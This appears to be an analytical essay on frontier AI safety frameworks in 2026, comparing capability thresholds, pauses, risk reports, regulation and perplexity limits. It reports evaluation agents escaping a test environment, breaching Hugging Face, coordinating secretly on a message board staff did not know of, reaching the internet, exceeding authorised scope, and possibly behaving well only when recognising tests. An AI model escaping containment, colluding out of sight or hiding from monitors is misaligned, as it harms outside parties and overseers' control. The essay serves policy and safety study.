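| Strengthened the safeguards before it had made a determination | The same: work has to start once a model appears likely to cross a threshold |
| Paused the Astra work that lacked the new controls | At Critical, a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | No specific rule |
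| Held back its largest run, for future versions of Astra | Extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but no rule for holding a particular run |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | Effective safeguards, with monitoring as one option |
| Told the public and the White House about a preliminary finding | Public information about results for major deployments |
| Judged the safeguards sufficient before release | The same |
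| Had not revised the framework when Astra reached Critical | An update that OpenAI expected to make before any model got there |

The framework required OpenAI to act but mostly left it to decide how. The 30-minute rule for alarms, the order in which work could resume and the conditions for restarting the largest run all came from decisions made that summer. A White House official described OpenAI's notice to the administration as voluntary.

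On 7 August the rule on halting development didn't strictly apply, because OpenAI hadn't determined that Astra was Critical. By 1 September OpenAI had made that determination, but on the same day it announced that the safeguards were good enough. Astra therefore never spent a day officially at Critical without safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient.

That could be a good warning, since the company noticed the danger early and prepared for it, so the formal finding didn't cause a crisis. But a less careful company could avoid ever having to halt by describing its model as "not ruled out" until the safeguards were ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy prevented this by requiring the same safeguards whether a model had reached a threshold or the company couldn't rule it out.

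OpenAI's conduct looks more like preparation than avoidance. It announced the worrying result within a day and stopped some work to its own disadvantage, and the new tests plausibly explain why the determination took weeks. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny that August, so another company, or OpenAI at another time, might have less reason to act so quickly.

The reason for the reinforcement learning pause is also not entirely clear. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident of July. Forlini reported that OpenAI told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the incident. In August, it had given the length of the pause but not its dates, so the pause may have begun before anyone suspected Astra of being Critical, in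 which case the capability threshold did not trigger it.

The incident also gave OpenAI a head start. Its engineers had been securing the research systems since July, so some of the controls that Astra needed were already being built on 7 August. Four weeks is therefore a poor estimate of the time a company starting from nothing would need.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment. They got into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Forlini, four other services that OpenAI hadn't named. OpenAI had not released the model responsible, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI staff later said the agents had been cooperating for months through a message board that employees didn't know about.

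Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

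The breach happened before release, and many of the framework's obligations begin at release. The framework does require protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but it is debatable whether an evaluation, even one with many agents, counts as such use.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using in its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already knew how to stop the attack but hadn't applied the safeguards where it took place. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it is easier to build a convincing test for an attack that has already happened. Still, the conclusion fits OpenAI's disclosure that before July it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored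 every training run or every other use of a model with tools.

A capability test is risky partly because thorough elicitation requires a version of the model that almost never refuses. In cybersecurity tests, staff also have to give this version something to attack. Testing whether a model is too dangerous to release may therefore be the most dangerous thing anyone has yet done with it. The developer needs good containment before it knows whether the model has the capability, so part of the response has to come before detection.

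Other companies had similar trouble that summer. Axios reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, said that a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. More outside testing would therefore not have removed the danger, and might have added to it if the testers' security was weak. When OpenAI announced the preliminary finding on Astra, it also promised to give its outside testing partners recommended security controls.

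OpenAI's new monitoring rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff can apply it before they determine anything about a new model's dangerous capabilities. They still need to judge how the model compares with Sol, but that is much easier than judging whether it meets the Critical threshold.

### When the response stops the testing

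If evaluations are dangerous, a careful company may stop them and lose the evidence it needs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations in late July. OpenAI staff said in early August that they were slowing testing while they improved security.

In September, OpenAI went further and halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task in one of the incidents behind the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 1 October as the restart date, so the pause must have begun around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models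 Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a misprint for the 20th.

The damage from a halt in testing depends on whether training continues. If it does, with scores doubling every four months, an 11-day gap in testing would require a warning margin about 6 percent wider, and a three-month gap one about 68 percent wider. If the company stops training too, the gap does little harm because its next model isn't getting more capable. OpenAI's September pause was therefore safer for detection than a halt of evaluations alone. The main remaining problem is models already in use, because people can keep finding ways to draw more capability from them.

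Anthropic had a reasonable motive for halting external evaluations, since the work might hurt third parties, but the halt also left more of the checking to its own staff. Outside testers are most useful when there is reason to doubt a company's own judgement, such as just after a serious incident.

OpenAI tried to limit this problem in August by moving safety and alignment work into its new secure environments ahead of other research. During the September pause, it also had to run AI agents to test whether its repairs worked. Teams of agents tried to escape from the research systems, and some succeeded. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses. It gave the fairly modest assurance that it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its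 monitors.

A complete ban on running capable models would have prevented those experiments, and the company would have restarted training with the flaws still in place. NDTV reported in October that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

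The September pause stopped more of OpenAI's work on its most capable models than the finding on Astra had, even though no capability threshold triggered it. This may be partly because an incident is easier to interpret than a test score. Once a model has reached the internet without permission, nobody needs to estimate the probability that it could. But a company that acts only on such evidence has to wait for something to go wrong, and the Hugging Face breach had already affected people outside OpenAI.

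### A model shelved for its behaviour

In late September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said OpenAI did so because the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The concern was how the model tended to behave, not a new capability.

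A threshold based only on capability would not have separated GPT-6.1 Astra from the original Astra if the two were about equally capable. OpenAI had released the original at the Critical level partly because it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was less reliable, OpenAI could have held it back despite the same capability finding.

A model's behaviour can still affect the response under the framework. To show that a Critical model is safe, staff may argue that it consistently follows instructions and avoids harmful actions. If tests show that it doesn't, the company needs other safeguards or has to withhold the model. By September, OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use.

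A model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test, so bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. The bad results therefore gave OpenAI fairly strong grounds for holding GPT-6.1 Astra back. Good results on the same tests would have been weaker grounds for declaring the model safe.

Developers continued to slow down for reasons that their thresholds didn't cover. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in pretraining. According to InfoCom, the company said the delay was independent of any security incidents. The same day, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

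## Which designs would let each half work without weakening the other?

Uncertain evidence rarely justifies a disruptive response, and people are slower to accept evidence when it would trigger one. Several designs try to avoid this problem. Some keep the early responses from being disruptive or separate the response from the finding, others have an outsider make the decision, and a few don't depend on finding a dangerous capability at all.

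### Cheap safeguards on weak evidence, costly ones on strong evidence

Under a graded policy, a developer might add filters after one worrying test and pause only if a harder test agrees. The earlier example shows what this can save, with a few changes. Suppose a dangerous model now causes a loss of 40 if nobody responds. Filters cost 1 and prevent half of that loss, while a pause costs 10 and prevents all of it. A follow-up test has the same error rates as the original, and its mistakes are independent. For 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, the results are:

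| Policy | Cost | Loss prevented | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after one alarm | 2,150 | 3,200 | 1,050 |
| Add filters after one alarm, and never pause | 215 | 1,600 | 1,385 |
| Add filters after one alarm, and pause after two | 1,058 | 2,880 | 1,822 |

The graded policy does best because the follow-up test clears most false alarms before the developer pauses anything. The developer pauses only about 20 safe models, compared with 135 if one alarm is enough to trigger a pause. The table leaves out the burden of running the follow-up test. If that burden is more than about 2 units per model, the graded policy loses its advantage over filters alone.

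Anthropic moved towards grading in October 2024. Under its original policy, reaching the threshold for models that could replicate themselves and adapt without human help automatically triggered higher safety standards. The company turned that threshold into a checkpoint, where staff would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research, with less demanding safeguards, but it doesn't add any.

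Grading somewhat reduces the pressure on the people judging the evidence, since an early finding places little burden on the company. The last step is still burdensome, though, and every extra step adds another boundary to define and argue about. Anthropic has come to doubt that capabilities divide neatly into levels, and it now considers a fixed list of controls for each future level "overly rigid". A sudden jump in capability could also take a model past all the lighter steps at once.

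### Reports without automatic consequences

Anthropic's current policy goes further and removes most of the automatic consequences. In each Risk Report, the company must estimate how much risk remains from each threat after its safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It must also review its earlier decisions to use powerful models internally.

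Anthropic lists the safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, as public goals, and grades itself on them. One goal is for its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic can change the goals, but it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because the company failed to meet it.

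A reviewer at Anthropic can now report that a model has crossed a threshold, and this usually won't force the company to stop. The main automatic consequence left is more scrutiny. Outside review becomes compulsory if a report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the risk themselves. The reviewers receive a nearly complete copy and publish their comments, including whether they think the redactions were reasonable. A company might still want to avoid this, but it is much less disruptive than a pause.

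The weakness is that a company can publish an alarming report and carry on as before. thezvi appreciates the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, which often reveal facts that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that anyone could write a legal requirement for such reports that a company like xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

Readers also depend on what the company lets them see. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news article hostile to Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Outsiders therefore know METR's estimate but can't check it.

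### Letting someone outside the company decide

Amodei has been asking for outside control since at least June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five principles, and he presented it as an early sketch. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report, describes them in detail:

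- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
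- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outsiders access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could stop companies from training or deploying models beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

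Such a law would change both incentives that distort a company's own finding. The official who decides whether a model has reached the capability threshold wouldn't lose revenue if it had. Competitors in the same country would have to follow the same rules, so a company that had to stop would have less reason to fear that a less careful rival would take its place.

Even if someone outside the company makes the decision, the policy still has to specify how much evidence is enough. If regulators had to prove that a model was dangerous, they would often get inconclusive results, as Anthropic did in biology, and be unable to act. If the company had to prove that its model was safe, regulators could act on an inconclusive test, but they would also block more harmless models. Amodei doesn't propose specific values for the thresholds. An agency would also have to hire from the small group of people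 who understand how these tests can mislead.

thezvi supports the idea of audits but worries that they would have no teeth. The major companies already test their models before release and let outsiders test them too, so a law that only required this would change little. The power to block a model would matter more, provided the agency was willing to use it against a very valuable company.

### Would outside control favour the largest companies?

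Critics have accused Amodei of asking for rules that suit Anthropic. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, who argues that only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply. He expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to shut AI down. The commentator Ed Dowd made a similar complaint about Amodei's September essay, arguing that open-source competitors would have to meet the standards too.

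Amodei's proposal would apply only to frontier companies, which protects ordinary startups that build products on somebody else's model. A small company about to reach the frontier would get less protection, because it would face the full set of rules with far fewer people to carry them out. Le Pogam's objection is strongest for such companies.

The charge about motive is harder to assess. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, replies that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and Anthropic had no lead to protect. But Amodei's consistency doesn't show that the rules would be fair, and a company can benefit from a rule that its chief executive sincerely believes in.

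The proposed law would also bind American developers but not Chinese ones. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore wants to combine the law with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. If those measures did not slow Chinese developers, each delay would use up part of that lead.

### What existing laws require

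Current law mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. According to Business Standard, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, test their models against attacks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents. None of these laws limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

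If a disclosure law lets a state fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which thezvi takes as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for real use.

Anthropic gives a more ordinary reason for dealing with the requirements of SB 53 and similar laws separately. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while those laws define such terms by specific thresholds. Both explanations could be true, but either way, an outsider has to check which promises appear in the document that the state can enforce.

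Audits have a similar limit. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers will check only whether the company followed its main procedures. They could confirm that a Risk Report reached the right people on time without asking whether the chief executive was right to approve it. To catch a biased finding, an auditor would have to examine the evidence and be free to disagree with the conclusion.

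Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the safety rules. Liability would give a company a reason to look for dangers the regulator hadn't thought of. But it may come too late for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

### Delays that need no detection

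In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, with an exemption for safety work. He wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

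The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The wait begins once staff recognise that a model advances the frontier, which is usually much easier than showing that it is dangerous.

A wait delays researchers by less than its full length, because they can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make them 1.5 times as fast, the work they do during a 14-day wait would have taken about 9.3 days with the new model, so they lose about 4.7 days. The table shows the time lost in other cases.

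| How much the new model speeds up research | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9.3 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The wait is therefore a small burden when a new model is only slightly better and a much larger one when the model is a big leap, which is when people most need time to study it. A graded policy also aims to match the burden to the size of the improvement, but it needs accurate tests to do so.

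Fourteen days isn't much time to study a model, since a single METR time-horizon evaluation can take that long. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time to follow up on a surprising result with another test. But the company would still need a response protocol for what to do if the tests find something alarming.

The exemption for safety work is open to abuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities work. The distinction isn't always clear, since a better method for training a model to follow instructions could make it both safer and more useful. Exempt work can also be risky, because a misaligned model could sabotage safety research. The wait also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation.

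Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining by six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security and alignment weren't good enough by January. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. One social media user quoted by Freedom Bunker suggested that Anthropic had missed its deadline and presented the delay as restraint.

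Some evidence counts against that suggestion. In a stock market prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic may also be able to check the schedule, if their access extends to training plans.

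A voluntary delay still puts the company that chooses it at a disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legally required wait would affect companies more evenly if it applied to every powerful model. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would mostly slow the leader and give competitors a chance to catch up.

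### Proof of safety before each step

Under OpenAI's proposals, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further, rather than continuing until a test finds a danger. The company's September proposal on safety documentation would apply this rule to frontier training runs. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a related practice, in which its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve risk assessments before more powerful training runs.

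With this default, an inconclusive capability test no longer lets a developer carry on. But someone still has to decide whether the safety argument is good enough, and the company has the same reasons to judge it generously, so the design works best when someone outside the company makes that decision. The default also makes the most difficult safeguards more urgent, because a developer that had to prove no state could steal its weights might have to stop for years.

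On 30 November, OpenAI proposed an industry-wide standard that would extend the idea to every developer. It would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity and partly by other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives the figures that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. The second column converts them to perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

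| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | An upgraded model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | OpenAI expects new capabilities but doesn't know which |

Developers can measure a model's perplexity during training without elaborate elicitation, so they could set a limit on it before they know which dangerous abilities to test for. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

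Better monitoring is a sensible first requirement if nobody knows which capability will come next, because it could help with many different dangers. It would also be hard to achieve, since OpenAI found its Astra model harder to monitor than its predecessor and safety research would have to reverse that trend. If nobody found a better monitor, companies that had agreed to the limit would have to stop at it or break their promise.

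### Why perplexity is hard to compare

OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, so another company can't compare its models with them directly. Companies also train on different data. A model that has seen a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model that has seen mostly books.

Even on the same text, companies can get different scores because their models divide it into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has an average log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and averages 1.0. Both total 200, so the models predicted the passage equally well, although the first seems better. Companies could correct for this by reporting the score per character, but that wouldn't remove the differences in training data.

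Perplexity also misses some of the ways models improve. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to performance on particular tasks, and that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) adds that gains made after pretraining may not affect perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have much the same gap as a limit on a model's size.

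A company that wanted to stay below a limit could also choose test data that its model did badly on. An outside body could prevent this by testing every model on the same secret text, but companies would have to give it access to their unreleased models. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the proposal.

### Drafting the trigger and the response together

Two proposals from 2025 plan the trigger and the safeguards together. Both address AI that automates AI research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which its author calls a rough research note, sets the danger threshold at AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means getting more from the same computing power, for example through better algorithms.

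The note gives two warning signs. One is that the company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The other is a test result, meant to catch sudden leaps that the first sign would miss. For example, it could be a model passing at least half of ten research tasks, chosen so that a model that failed more than half almost certainly couldn't speed up progress threefold. If either sign appears, the company must pause unless it already has the required protections. These include security against attacks by states, monitoring to stop misaligned models from corrupting their successors, and outside approval for major decisions.

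The note also covers cases where a model does well on the tasks but staff don't think it will speed up research much. They can pause and let a few employees use the model in a randomised trial. If they then decide to continue, they have to review the decision every month for six months and choose a new test that would make them pause. A positive test therefore always leads to a definite next step, even if the company thinks the test is wrong.

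But the 18-month warning sign could come very late. Suppose a company's pace rises steadily from the normal rate to three times that rate over 18 months. Its average pace is then twice normal, so it makes three years' worth of progress by the same day it reaches the danger threshold. The note allows a shorter measure, one year's worth of progress in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. In this example, that measure would give six months' warning.

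Six months may still be too short. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Their paper came out of a workshop of 20 experts, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities and Western safety organisations. They match two thresholds with four safeguards:

| Threshold | Danger | Safeguard |
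|---|---|---|
| AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering | Agents sabotage safety work | Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models |
| The same | Agents use computing power for unauthorised purposes | Tools that detect serious misuse of computing power |
| Agents can quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help | Governments fall behind | Rapid disclosure of potentially catastrophic risks to the home government |
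| The same | Thieves or the agents themselves spread the software | Security against well-resourced attackers, insiders and AI systems |

Clymer and colleagues treat the thresholds as deadlines and describe them as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They want companies to start work immediately, without waiting for a test. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, which showed that an alarm is of little use when the lead time is two years. However, companies may build safeguards they never need, since Clymer and colleagues accept that models may never cross the higher threshold. Their proposal also does not specify what a company should do if it reaches a threshold unprepared, a case that Forethought's automatic pause covers.

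The tools for detecting misuse of computing power might already have been useful in 2026, against the hidden message board that OpenAI's agents used.

METR's November finding shows how much the wording of a trigger can matter. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 / 1.2). Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, so these figures would not meet it.

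Forethought's warning sign might have appeared, because it is measured against the slower progress of 2020–23 and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. But METR measured how well models complete tasks, and some of that improvement may come from extra computing power, which Forethought doesn't count. Staff would need separate figures for software progress to tell. If the sign had appeared, Forethought's plan would have required Anthropic to pause unless its protections were ready, while Anthropic's own policy would have allowed it to continue.
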